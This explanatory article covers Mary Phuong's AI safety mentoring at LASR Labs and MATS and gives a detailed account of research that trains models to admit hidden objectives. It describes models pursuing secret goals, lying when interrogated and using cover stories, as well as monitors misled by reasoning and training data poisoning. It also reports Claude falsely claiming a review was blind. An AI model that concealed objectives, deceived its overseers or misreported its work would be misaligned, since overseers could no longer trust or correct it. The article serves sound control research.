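# Mary Phuong's mentoring in LASR Labs and other AI safety research programmes

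## Mary Phuong and the programmes that train new AI safety researchers

Mary Phuong is a research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. She mentors people who are new to AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. She mentors through two programmes, London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs and MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Both recruit people with technical ability, cover their living costs for ten to thirteen weeks, and have them carry out a research project under a more experienced supervisor.

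Phuong is on DeepMind's Frontier Safety Loss of Control team. Her mentor profile, MATS's *Mary Phuong*, describes the job as helping to ensure that models the company runs internally could not cause severe harm or commit sabotage, even if that were their goal. This work is called AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm even if they are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with their developers' goals. Much other safety research aims to give a model good goals, while control researchers assume that this may have failed and study whether the monitoring and security around the model would still prevent serious harm. Phuong was still at DeepMind in July 2026, when the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) listed her under that affiliation.

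Her earlier work was on dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do a particular harmful thing if it tried. Some concerned catastrophic misuse by people, and others concerned scheming, in which a model works covertly towards its own ends while appearing to cooperate. The scheming evaluations measured two abilities that a scheming model would need, stealth (pursuing a hidden objective without being caught) and situational awareness (understanding what it is and the circumstances it is running in). Phuong is first author of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), with 26 co-authors, and of *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), with eight.

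In one task from HiddenAgenda, a suite of tests from the 2024 work, a model plays a tutor who helps a user learn about a new topic but has secret instructions to show the user a suspicious link. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), a later mentored project, fine-tuned a model to admit to secret instructions of this kind and used HiddenAgenda tasks to test whether it would. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, in this case 770.

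### What the programmes offer

People who want to move into AI safety often have the technical skills but lack a research record in the field, which hiring teams would most like to see. LASR Labs and MATS both exist to help them build one. MATS, an educational nonprofit, describes a "talent pipeline bottleneck" in the call for its winter 2027 cohort, and says it looks for people whom the usual routes overlook, including technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. LASR Labs promises people who take part "a published result and evidence that you can do research". Its past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and PhDs in chemistry and physics who had done no AI safety research before.

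LASR Labs is the more tightly organised of the two. It runs full-time for 13 weeks, in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. Applicants go through a skills assessment and an interview. Those who get in spend an opening "week 0" studying and criticising a handful of possible projects, with help from the staff. The programme includes this week because two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, which makes choosing the question part of the research. At the end of the week, participants state their preferences and the staff match them into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor.

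Each team spends the remaining 12 weeks on a paper, which it must either post online as a preprint, without peer review, or submit to a workshop or conference. Because every team is supposed to produce a paper, the existence of a LASR paper is weak evidence of quality, and where it later appeared is more informative.

Alongside the research, staff run workshops on writing, engineering and research, bring in outside speakers, coach participants on their careers and help them keep to their plans. The most recent call for applications, for a round from 11 January to 9 April 2027, adds guidance from LASR Labs on automating research workflows, and lists skill with automated research among the reasons to apply. It also raises the stipend to £15,000, from £11,000 in the summers of 2025 and 2026. LASR also covers food, office space and travel. Part of the money has come from Open Philanthropy, a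 large funder of work on catastrophic risks now called Coefficient Giving, which recommended a grant of £230,010, enough for about twenty stipends at the old rate.

MATS is bigger and more loosely structured. Its fellows are grouped into streams, each working with one mentor or set of mentors on related projects. The streams belong to broad tracks, now seven in all, which range from empirical research and theory to policy, systems security and biosecurity. Applicants first apply to tracks and then, if they advance, to as many streams within those tracks as they like. MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, applicants may face interviews, coding assessments, work tests or writing samples. MATS may disqualify anyone who uses a language model to write an application where the form does not allow it.

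In summer 2025, MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors for a ten-week research phase, after 115 people had applied to mentor. For summer 2026, it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its largest cohort to date, which would lower the ratio from about 1.7 fellows per mentor to 1.2. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an analysis of that application round, this was also the first cohort for which MATS reviewed applications centrally instead of leaving this to each stream. MATS followed it with its first autumn cohort, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. It scheduled the autumn cohort for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December 2026, in Berkeley and London.

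The winter 2027 cohort will run for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April. Fellows receive $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in the autumn, along with housing, meals and travel. Those on technical tracks also get up to $16,000 a month for computing. After the main programme, fellows can apply to continue for another six to twelve months with funding and a mentor. MATS says that in recent cohorts it accepted roughly 80% of those who applied.

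SPAR is a part-time, remote programme in which a mentor proposes a three-month project, picks the mentees and supervises them for 2 to 10 hours a week. Mentees typically work 5 to 20 hours a week. In spring 2026, SPAR offered more than 130 projects.

### Who decides, who manages, what is due

Anyone choosing between LASR Labs and MATS, or judging what a supervisor contributed to a paper, needs to know how each programme divides responsibility.

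| | LASR Labs | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the project | Participants state preferences among a handful of projects in week 0, and staff match them into teams | It varies by stream: some mentors assign a direction, some offer a list, some settle the topic in discussion with the fellow |
| Who manages the work | Staff support and manage the team, and the supervisor guides the research | Fellows carry out their own projects with guidance from a mentor, and a research manager tracks progress |
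| What participants must deliver | A paper, written and submitted | By tradition, a research plan midway and a presentation at the closing symposium |

MATS streams vary widely in how projects are chosen. In one summer 2026 stream, on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows. In another, on the mathematical foundations of AI agents, the mentor talks through the current state of the research and aims to settle on a topic by the second week. The stream led by Anthropic researchers opens with project pitches, and fellows then have about a week to try projects out before submitting their preferences. Phuong proposes about five projects and lets the fellows choose.

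The programmes also manage participants differently. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. Research managers on the MATS staff also meet most fellows and mentors weekly to discuss strategy and clear obstacles. LASR Labs staff direct their teams more firmly, and the programme advertises group accountability as one of its attractions. A finished LASR paper also reflects the work of three or four full-time participants and of staff organised to get papers out, which makes the supervisor's contribution hard to isolate.

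LASR Labs opens applications before announcing the round's supervisors, so applicants join the programme first and find a project later. MATS applicants apply to streams that list a mentor's name and interests. Someone who wants to work with Phuong can therefore apply to her MATS stream, if she is offering one, but can't count on working with her when applying to LASR Labs. Because MATS fellows choose their stream, Phuong's are likely to arrive already interested in AI control, which may not be true of a LASR team.

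### When Phuong took part

Dating Phuong's own involvement takes some piecing together from supervisor lists, calls for applications and the papers themselves.

The good evidence of Phuong's involvement with LASR Labs is from 2025. Her stream description for prospective fellows, MATS's *Mary Phuong*, lists representative papers, including a study of data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data) whose file name marks it as LASR work from 2025. The time stamp in the file's web address corresponds to 24 October 2025, the last day of the summer round, which LASR Labs had scheduled to begin on 28 July, so the paper very likely came out of that round. LASR described its purpose at the time as reducing the risk of losing control of advanced AI, which Phuong's team at DeepMind also works on.

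She does not appear to have supervised in the next round, in winter 2026. LASR Labs named six supervisors for that round and did not suggest there were others: Kola Ayonrinde, Noah Siegel, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Stefan Heimersheim, David Africa and Robert Kirk.

It is less clear whether Phuong supervised a team in summer 2026. LASR's call for winter 2027 names nine supervisors from "the current and previous cohort", and Phuong is not one of them either. But her absence is weak evidence, because the list also omits Ayonrinde, Siegel and Kirk, half of the winter 2026 supervisors, although it should cover their round. LASR had not yet announced any supervisors for winter 2027 when it issued the call.

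The earliest mention of MATS is in the 2025 self-report paper, where Li and colleagues thank MATS for a research environment and computing support. They name Phuong and Daniel Tan as the two co-advisors. They do not give a cohort or say whether MATS brought Li and Phuong together.

By 2026 Phuong was advertising for fellows under her own name. One version of the stream description, MATS's *Mary Phuong*, offers an "AI control focussed stream", probably in person in London. The number in its web address suggests it was for MATS's tenth cohort, which ran in summer 2026. A later version, MATS's *Mary Phuong (GDM stream)*, is undated but was online in May 2026, when MATS was taking applications for the autumn. It is somewhat wider in scope, covering evaluations of loss-of-control risk more broadly as well as control, and its sample projects now include tests of how well models can reason in ways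 that a human reader cannot follow. Both versions offer mentorship, but neither shows whether MATS placed fellows with her, or how many.

DeepMind also has a joint stream, apparently for autumn 2026, but it is uncertain whether Phuong mentors in it. The description, MATS's *Google DeepMind*, names one mentor, Victoria Krakovna, who co-authored both of Phuong's evaluation papers. Many of the suggested projects match those in Phuong's own stream, in places almost word for word, including countermeasures against collusion when one model monitors another and a study of how far a scheming model could undermine control by always acting borderline suspicious. The joint stream may well have absorbed hers. Fellows in the joint stream rank projects from a shared list, and the organisers then sort them into teams, each project with its own primary mentor. If the streams have merged, applicants who want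 to work with Phuong would therefore have less say over whether they do.

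## How Phuong chooses projects and fellows and supervises them

Even if the joint DeepMind stream has replaced Phuong's own, her stream description for summer 2026 is her fullest public account of how she mentors. The version on MATS's website in early 2026 includes a passage on her mentoring style. The November 2026 version repeats the project ideas and selection criteria, but lacks that passage, her preference on team size and her list of papers. She probably hadn't changed her mind, since another mentor's page, MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, also lost its passage on mentoring style, which suggests a website redesign. What she wrote about supervision is only known to hold for MATS in early 2026. She may work differently at LASR Labs, where staff manage the teams.

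### Choosing a project

Phuong proposes about five projects and asks fellows to "red-team" them, which means looking for reasons why each might fail or not matter. The fellows then develop the ideas and choose one to own. LASR's week 0 similarly has fellows start by criticising the mentor's ideas. Red-teaming probably prepares fellows to work without much direction, since they have to understand why a project is worth doing before they commit to it.

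Phuong doesn't say how long this takes. In *The serious people are in War Mode* (2026), a fellow who attended MATS from January to March that year writes that most teams seemed to spend up to two weeks looking at one or two projects before starting work. The fellow's own team, in a different stream, explored for about five of the twelve weeks.

Fellows can also propose their own project if it sounds promising, but Phuong warns that she would "just be less useful as an advisor". Jacob Merizian of the UK AI Security Institute, who also mentors control research in London, similarly prefers topics close to Merizian's own work because high-level advice on them is more likely to be good, according to MATS's *Jacob Merizian*. The warning matters more with a mentor who leaves the daily work to fellows, because such a mentor mainly offers knowledge of the field. Someone with a firm idea outside AI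 control would lose much of the benefit of working with Phuong in particular.

Her description lists eight project ideas that had excited her, some of which had already become papers. She expected the actual projects to be similar. Four of the eight are about detecting misbehaviour, mostly by monitoring what a model does or the reasoning it writes out. Two concern harm that a model could do from inside an AI company, by poisoning training data or sabotaging research. Another is a study of debate between untrusted models. The last would develop tests for the abilities a model needs to scheme, which continues Phuong's earlier work on evaluations.

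None of the eight ideas is mainly about giving a model better goals, as one would expect from someone who works on AI control. Phuong writes that AI companies could use the tests of scheming abilities in safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and that other people could use the tests to advocate for control. Another idea, to train a version of a model for honesty and have it monitor the original, closely matches an experiment in the self-report paper by Li and colleagues.

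### What Phuong looks for in fellows

Phuong names four qualities of a good fellow but gives an explicit reason for only one, familiarity with the field. For the other three, she describes what a good fellow can do, and the reader has to infer her reasons from how she runs the stream.

Phuong requires fellows to write good code quickly and independently, especially for experiments on openly available language models. Her examples include training models, manipulating their internals and building agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks with tools. Fellows also need to debug code and build on a codebase that other people partly wrote. She calls this requirement "Collaborative" engineering, and the emphasis makes sense because fellows will share one set of experiments for ten or twelve weeks.

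Familiarity with the field means knowing about capability evaluations, model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it) and above all AI control. An applicant should know, for instance, why it is useful to monitor a model's written reasoning. Phuong says this familiarity makes it much easier to communicate and to agree on what the project is for, and that fellows need it for day-to-day decisions. A team that meets its mentor once a week makes most of those decisions without her.

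Phuong uses "conceptual research ability" to mean coming up with interesting experiments that fit the project plan, and prioritising well. As an example of evidence, she gives a published paper on which the applicant was the main person deciding how to design the experiments. That is a high bar for a programme that, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, requires no previous experience in AI safety. But it is only an example, and the paper could be in another field, so a physicist or machine learning engineer who had designed a study could meet the bar and then read up on control before applying.

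Her entry on communication is the longest. She wants fellows who can explain their ideas, methods and results, and she puts writing ahead of speaking. She also wants people who notice when they are confused or unhappy and say so, who can disagree respectfully and admit mistakes, and who will commit to the team's direction. Part of this is about getting on with teammates, but it also protects the project, because a mentor who isn't watching the work learns of problems mainly when somebody tells her.

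Phuong doesn't explain how she tests for any of this. Neel Nanda, who leads the team at DeepMind that studies the internal workings of models, relies heavily on watching applicants do research. Nanda (2025) explained in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* that applicants for the winter 2026 cohort spent about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice and sent in a write-up. The best 32 or so entered a paid five-week online phase, which ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and about eight went on to the main programme. The process demands a lot from everyone, but it lets people without a track record show what they can do. In one earlier cohort, five of Nanda's eight fellows had done almost no research of this kind before. An applicant judged on Phuong's written criteria may have to rely more on past work.

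### Working in pairs, with a weekly meeting

Phuong prefers fellows to work in pairs or groups of three within the stream. She is happy for outside collaborators to join as long as they commit to the project full-time. She describes herself as "pretty hands-off" and expects fellows to take full charge of the project, updating or consulting her as needed. She says she wants them to succeed, and is happy to advise on the project's direction, designing experiments, interpreting results and getting unstuck. She'll also break ties when a team can't decide.

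Phuong has one regular meeting a week with her fellows, who go through their results and their plans for the following week. Between meetings, she comments on documents, answers messages on Slack and holds extra meetings when they would be useful. A weekly meeting is the norm at MATS, where her fellows would also have their research manager to turn to.

According to the self-report paper's statement of author contributions, Chloe Li led the project, developed the fine-tuning technique, proposed and ran the experiments, and wrote the paper. Phuong and her co-adviser, Daniel Tan, both shaped the direction of the research and gave feedback on experimental design. Phuong also gave feedback on how to interpret the results and how to frame the paper in relation to control and auditing. Tan suggested directions for the fine-tuning and gave feedback on successive versions of the technique and on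 the writing.

This fits Phuong's account of herself. She lists direction, design and interpretation among the things she advises on, and the technique and experiments were Li's. Tan seems to have been closer to the method, while Phuong connected the work to the wider problem of controlling untrustworthy models. But contribution statements are brief and polite, and this one doesn't show how many hours anyone spent. Li also had more help than a single hands-off mentor would provide, since there were two advisers and the acknowledgements thank seven researchers for discussions and comments, including Rohin Shah, who co-authored both of Phuong's evaluation papers. Li was the only author who wasn't an adviser, so Phuong either came to prefer pairs later or doesn't insist on them.

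### How other mentors compare

Phuong schedules about as much time with fellows as Conmy and Nanda do. Conmy was at DeepMind when he wrote the fuller version of MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, and has since moved to Anthropic. He met fellows as a group for an hour a week, while Nanda offered each pair an hour and a half. The mentors differ more in how much they steer and in who gets in touch first.

Conmy "fairly frequently" arranged extra meetings to see how fellows were doing, including about things unrelated to the project. Phuong also offers extra meetings, but she tells fellows to consult her as needed, which suggests that she mostly leaves it to them to ask. Conmy enjoys "being pretty involved in projects", and finds it easier to steer a project than to teach somebody to execute fast from scratch. Speed therefore matters most in Conmy's stream, and Conmy can supply some of the judgement about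 what to do next. Phuong wants speed too, but she expects fellows to bring more of that judgement. A fast programmer who has never had to choose a research question would probably be better off with someone like Conmy.

Nanda's way of supervising is closer to Phuong's. Past fellows have told him that he is motivating and good at finding flaws in a plan, but that he expects people to work independently and can be blunt. Nanda also argues that so little contact can be enough. Research depends partly on daily coding and execution, and partly on "research taste", the judgement needed to pick a good problem, design a clean experiment or abandon a dead end. Taste takes years to acquire, because it can take a long time to find out whether a decision was right, but using it takes very little time, so a supervisor can provide it to a team in an hour or so a week. Phuong doesn't make this argument,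 but she offers to advise on nearly the same things. The approach depends on the mentor hearing about the decisions that matter while there is still time to change them.

Nanda has also supervised many more people, about 60 MATS fellows according to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, so an applicant has far more evidence about his mentoring.

Other mentors' supervision styles cover a wider range. Merizian describes a "high-touch" style, with at least two hours of one-to-one meetings a week. He may be the most useful alternative for someone who wants to do control research in London with closer supervision. In an older list of MATS mentors, *AI Evaluations*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described his style as "pretty low-touch" and warned that fellows would have to carry out projects fairly independently. Phuong's approach is towards the looser end of this range, but it isn't unusual.

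### What a hands-off mentor asks of a fellow

Phuong says explicitly that fellows must run the project, keep her informed and arrive each week with results and a plan. The points below about the risks and whom this suits are inferences from her description and from what fellows in other streams have written.

The most obvious risk is finding out too late that an experiment was a bad idea. The fellow who wrote *The serious people are in War Mode* had two mentors with full-time jobs, who were usually unavailable between weekly meetings except when they had free time on Slack. The fellow found the meetings very valuable, but sometimes learned in them that a whole day had gone on something "doomed from the start". With Phuong, a team that waits for the meeting could lose up to a week of a ten-week programme. The sensible precaution is to send her a written plan for any time-consuming experiment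 before running it. She has offered to comment on documents, and this may be one reason she values writing so highly.

Fellows may also hide their difficulties. Raymond Douglas, who took part in MATS in 2023, wrote in *picking mentors for research programmes* (2023) that this is easier with a remote mentor, who can't look into the office and see that work has stalled. Douglas's team had a mentor on another continent, and wished they had realised sooner that they could treat the mentor as a collaborator instead of a boss to report to. Phuong planned to run her stream in person, which should help. But "update me as needed" leaves fellows to decide when an update is needed, and people who are stuck are often slow to admit it. Fellows also can't assume that her silence means approval, since she may not have seen the work.

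AI coding agents make this harder. The *War Mode* fellow asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to set up blind reviews in which other copies of Claude would guess what behaviour a dataset showed. Claude frequently put the name of the behaviour in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. That was in early 2026, and newer models may do better. But a mentor who sees a summary once a week is unlikely to catch such mistakes, so fellows have to inspect the data and the setup themselves.

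Other people at the programme can make up for some of what a distant mentor misses. The same fellow found the research managers surprisingly helpful, and avoided two dead ends because other fellows mentioned over dinner that somebody was already working on those ideas. Phuong's fellows might get less of this help, since most MATS fellows work in Berkeley and her stream was planned for London.

All this suits people who have already led a project, in any field, and want the next one to be their own. Someone who has never done research could find the ten weeks frustrating, and LASR Labs looks like a safer place for them to start because its staff manage each team. Douglas saw some fellows waver at the beginning because they had expected more direction than their mentors meant to give, while others were given a ready-made project and would have liked more freedom. Phuong at least tells applicants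 in advance which kind of mentor she is. Douglas recommends asking people a mentor has supervised before how it works in practice, and for Phuong the obvious person to ask is Li.

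## A supervised project in full: teaching models to admit hidden objectives

Li's project with Phuong and Tan began with a weakness in an obvious safety check, which is to ask a model whether it has been working towards something it shouldn't. Li and colleagues call this interrogation, meaning systematic questioning of a model about its objectives and behaviour after a task. It takes few resources and needs no access to the model's internals, but a model that will pursue a secret objective may also lie about having one. In earlier tests by other researchers, OpenAI's o1 mostly kept denying its malicious actions when questioned about them.

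Their method is self-report fine-tuning (SRFT), which trains a model to give some false factual answers and then admit them when asked. They hoped that a model trained to admit small errors would also admit more serious secrets, which the training doesn't cover. Li, Phuong and Tan published the work at ICLR 2026, a leading peer-reviewed conference on machine learning.

### The training

Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, write 385 high-school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer, and used an Anthropic model to check them. Each question appears twice in the training data, for 770 examples in all. In every example, the user asks the question, the model answers, and the user then asks whether the answer was true. In half the examples the model answers correctly and stands by its answer, and in the other half it gives the wrong answer and then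 admits that it was false. For example, the user asks for the term for the death of cells from injury or disease, which is necrosis. In the false version, the model answers apoptosis, the body's orderly way of disposing of cells, and then says that it wasn't telling the truth.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples, training it to produce both the false answers and the admissions. On new questions of the same kind, the original model was right about 99% of the time, while the trained model gave false answers to 39%. But when asked whether an answer was true, the trained model replied correctly 96% of the time.

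### The test

Li and colleagues tested the models on four long tasks, lasting 20 to 150 turns, that looked very different from the training. Two are tutoring tasks adapted from Phuong's HiddenAgenda suite, with GPT-4.1 playing the user in place of the original human participants. The first is the task with the suspicious link, and in the second the tutor secretly tries to get the user's email address. The remaining two tasks come from a suite called SHADE-Arena and have the model arrange travel. Its secret objective in one is to book flights on a particular airline, although they cost far more, and in the other it is to share somebody's location with an outsider indefinitely.

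The researchers put the secret objective and an order to keep it confidential in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. For each task, they recorded 20 runs with a secret objective and 20 clean runs without one, then interrogated the model ten times per run. The simplest interrogation was a choice between two statements, one admitting to hidden goals beyond helping the user and the other denying them. The clean runs were needed to check for false confessions, because confessions would be no use for detecting secret objectives if the model also confessed without one.

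They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are correct) and recall (the share of runs with a secret objective in which the model admits it).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model admits its secret in 97 of 100 runs where it has one, and makes one false admission in 100 runs where it has none. Its recall is 97/100, or 0.97, and its precision is 97/98, or about 0.99, so its F1 score is about 0.98. A model that never admits a real secret scores 0, no matter how few false admissions it makes.

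### What the interrogations found

The trained model scored 0.98 on average across the four tasks, and GPT-4.1 without this training scored 0. Questions that didn't mention hidden goals also worked fairly well. Asking whether the model was being honest and transparent scored 0.84, and asking whether it was complying with the user or with its developer's rules scored 0.81 to 0.89. Asking about harm scored much lower, at 0.32 and 0.55, partly because some of the secrets, such as overpaying for flights, aren't obviously harmful.

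Li and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0 to 1%, but the detailed counts in their appendix show 21 and 22 false admissions in 200 clean interrogations on each of the two tutoring tasks, or about 11%. Those counts give an overall F1 score of 0.96, which matches the result for a second wording of the question, not the wording used for the headline result. The lower rate may well be right for the first wording, but an auditor shouldn't rely on it for both.

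The F1 score understates how much the false-positive rate matters in practice, because half of the test runs had a secret objective. If only one run in a thousand had one, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about ten false admissions for every true one, and a rate of 11% would produce about 110. An admission would then be a reason to investigate but far from proof of a secret objective.

The researchers also tried to recover the secret objective itself. After the opening choice between two statements, the interrogator asked the model to complete a sentence about its secret objective, then asked for further details. The researchers split each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least half of a run's ten interrogations. They repeated the test after giving the model a cover story, which was a harmless objective to confess to if it let slip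 that it had a secret one.

| Secret objective | Details recovered | Details recovered when the model had a cover story |
|---|---|---|
| Favour one airline | 55% | 40% |
| Share a person's location | 100% | 95% |
| Obtain an email address | 55% | 7% |
| Pass on a suspicious link | 28% | 13% |

The untrained model revealed nothing on any task. Li and colleagues conclude that SRFT withstands a cover story on three of the four tasks, all but the email address. That is generous for the link task, where recovery halved, although with 20 runs the difference could be chance.

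It is less certain that SRFT beats the best simple alternative, which is to write the start of the model's answer so that it begins by admitting a secret. OpenAI doesn't allow this, so the researchers tried it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With no cover story, they recovered every detail on all four tasks, but Claude was more forthcoming to begin with and revealed up to 40% of the details on a task without any help. A cover story cut the success of prewritten openings by 40 to 48 percentage points on three tasks. These results don't show how the two methods would compare on the same model.

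SRFT doesn't make a model behave better, since the trained model achieved its secret objectives about as often as before. Its admissions reveal what it was instructed to do, whether or not it succeeded, which makes the method well suited to AI control.

### Why admitting small errors carries over

Li and colleagues tested whether the method would work without training the model to give false answers, since that seems a perverse way to make a model more honest. They kept the false answers in the examples for the model to read, but trained it only on the admissions. Most of the benefit disappeared. Detection fell sharply on two tasks, and the interrogator recovered no details on any of the four.

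The likely reason is that the model had almost nothing to learn from the admissions alone. The original GPT-4.1 already admitted the error nearly every time it was shown a false answer as its own. But when the researchers trained a model on the first answers without the admissions, it judged its own answers correctly only about 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Learning to answer falsely apparently made it less honest about its answers too. In the full method, training on the admissions corrects this new dishonesty, and that correction seems to be what carries over. Part of the benefit came back when they trained on admissions alone but added an instruction to answer falsely, which is consistent with this explanation.

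A second experiment tested whether an admission has to match the facts or what the model believes. These are the same for easy questions, so the researchers used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They chose ones that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, and treated that answer as its belief. They then built two training sets, one in which the model judged its answers by the facts and said they were wrong, and another in which it judged them by its beliefs and said they were correct.

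The benefit mostly disappeared with the first set and largely returned with the second, so a model trained to call its mistakes true was more likely to admit its hidden objectives than one trained to call them false. The habit that carries over looks more like reporting what the model takes to be true than admitting errors.

In smaller experiments, reversing one in ten of the admissions weakened the method, so anyone building on it needs clean data. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data did no harm and improved the recovery of details. Adding an instruction during training to admit factual errors reduced recovery to zero on two tasks, perhaps because the model learned only to follow that instruction.

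### Side effects and limits

SRFT also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow the system prompt when it conflicted with the user. Li and colleagues wrote 247 test cases with such conflicts, for instance when the system prompt forbids personal opinions and the user asks for one. The original model followed the system prompt in 72% of cases and the trained model in 61%. Training on the false answers caused the drop, since a model trained only on the first answers complied in 29% of cases, while one trained only on the admissions complied in 78%.

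This complicates the main result, because the order to keep the objective secret was in the system prompt too. A model might reveal its secret because it has become more honest or because it has become worse at following orders. Li and her co-authors think disobedience contributed but was probably not the main cause. The experiment with reversed admissions supports this view, since it left the false answers unchanged and still weakened the effect. They recommend a better test, which would give the model a reason for secrecy that doesn't come from the system prompt.

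They found little loss of ability on hard benchmarks of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, or on Humanity's Last Exam. The trained model tended to give short answers without showing its working, which hurt its scores, but it matched the original model when prompted to reason step by step. They took this as a sign that the false answers hadn't spread far beyond questions like those in training.

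A developer could avoid the side effects by leaving the working model unchanged and training a copy to answer questions on its behalf. The copy receives the transcript of the original's run and answers the interrogator as if the run had been its own. This experiment resembles one of Phuong's project ideas. The approach worked less well. The F1 score on the main question fell from 0.98 to 0.90, recovery of the airline objective fell from 55% to 15%, and the copy withstood cover stories on fewer tasks.

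The most serious limit is that the secret objectives were in the prompt, where the model could still read them during the interrogation. A model that had picked up a bad goal in training would have no written description of it, and might be unable to describe the goal even if it answered honestly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to such goals, which worry control researchers most. They add that an instruction to keep a secret may be a fairly weak incentive. The evidence also comes from only one model, GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best models.

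### The follow-up: fewer errors, less honesty

In spring 2026, Purvi Chaurasia worked on the problem of the false answers in a SPAR project with Tan and Li, who was now in a supporting role. They wanted to know whether a model could learn from mistakes it already makes, without anyone having to teach it new ones. They built two training sets from questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly 40 to 80% of the time. The wrong answers in one set were GPT-4.1's own mistakes, while those in the other were answers it never gave, as in the original method.

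Training on the model's own mistakes greatly reduced the loss of accuracy. On simple factual questions that GPT-4.1 had previously answered correctly, the model trained on outside errors was wrong 48% of the time, while the one trained on its own mistakes was wrong 11% of the time. Chaurasia and colleagues also tested the model from the original paper, which was wrong 43% of the time.

This makes the earlier benchmark results less reassuring. On the benchmarks, the model worked through hard problems at length, whereas SRFT had taught it to give short false answers to short factual questions, which users often ask. The 39% error rate in the original paper was already a sign of the problem, and the follow-up found it on a separate set of questions. Chaurasia and her co-authors conclude that SRFT is suitable only for auditing, so the realistic way to use it is to train a copy of the model.

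The more accurate model, trained on its own mistakes, was also much less candid. In one test, the researchers gave each model an answer to defend, told it to conceal any mistake, and then asked whether the answer had been truthful. The model trained on outside errors admitted to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it called correct ones untruthful. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the gap was 5 points, no better than for GPT-4.1 without this training. On the two tutoring tasks, the model trained on outside errors again admitted its secret objectives almost every time, while the other did far worse.

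A natural explanation is that the model believes its own mistakes, so training it to disown them teaches it to contradict its beliefs. This would fit the earlier experiment with expert-level questions. But Chaurasia and colleagues found that models trained on mistakes GPT-4.1 made only occasionally did about as badly as models trained on mistakes it made most of the time. The comparison was small and used a single evaluation, so it doesn't rule the explanation out. They call the project a negative result and say the most important next step is to repeat it on other models.

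The two papers use the term "on-policy" differently. It normally describes output that a model produces itself. Li and colleagues call the false answers in SRFT on-policy because the model learns to produce them during training. Chaurasia and her co-authors call the same recipe off-policy because the wrong answers originally came from outside the model, and keep "on-policy" for mistakes the model made before any training. The first paper's finding that on-policy errors work best is therefore compatible with the second's finding that off-policy errors do.

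### Other ways to train for honesty

Anthropic tested a broader range of dishonest models in a study listed under November 2025 on its *Alignment Science Blog*. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025*, a review of that month's research, the study covered 32 models with different forms of dishonesty. The best method, fine-tuning on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception, raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, or to 65% with suitable prompting. The reviewers thought that none of the methods in the study looked like a real success. The figures aren't comparable with SRFT's 0.98, but they suggest that the four tasks in Li's paper may have been relatively easy.

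Training doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar cases as it did for Li. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to spot other models' lies. They found that on unfamiliar cases the trained models barely beat models that had only been prompted to do it.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt to deal with SRFT's main limit. They fine-tuned many models, each to have a known behaviour, and then trained one small add-on that makes any of them describe what it has learned. The add-on also works on models it wasn't trained on. On a benchmark of 56 models that had been trained to have particular behaviours and then trained not to confess them, an AI investigator using the add-on identified the behaviour 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best method.

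This is a harder and more realistic test than a secret written in a prompt, but the method requires much more training. SRFT needs 770 short examples and one round of fine-tuning, while Shenoy and colleagues built nearly 700 models to train their add-on. Models with the add-on also often report behaviours they don't have. In one case, the add-on was applied to a model with 52 trained-in behaviours that all served one hidden goal, which was to get a high score from the system that graded its answers. The model reported 16 of the behaviours but never mentioned the goal.

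## The other papers, and what is known of Phuong's influence

At least four mentored projects have led to papers with Phuong as a co-author: Li's, two from LASR Labs and one from MATS. The evidence that she supervised the LASR Labs and MATS projects comes from the papers' credits or the programmes' records. Her list of representative papers is weaker evidence of supervision, since it can include any work she considers typical.

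### Two papers from LASR Labs

*CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav et al., 2025) found that reading a model's written reasoning helps to catch subtle sabotage, although the reasoning can also mislead the monitor. The team had five members, one more than LASR's usual maximum: Benjamin Arnav, Pablo Bernabeu-Perez, Nathan Helm-Burger, Tim Kostolansky and Hannes Whittingham. They named Phuong as their supervisor in a forum summary, *Unfaithful Reasoning Can Fool Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, posted on 2 June 2025. LASR's summer round began eight weeks later, so they must have worked in an earlier round.

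The paper appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, which, like ICLR, is a leading machine learning conference. LASR Labs lists three papers from that year's main conference among its recent highlights, and this is presumably one of them.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that filtering a training dataset may not remove deliberately planted harmful examples. This is very likely the data-poisoning study from LASR's summer 2025 round that Phuong lists on her stream page. Andrew Draganov, Tolga Dur and Anandmayi Bhongade share equal credit and are listed in random order. Phuong is listed last, outside that group, as supervisors usually are, but the paper doesn't specify her role.

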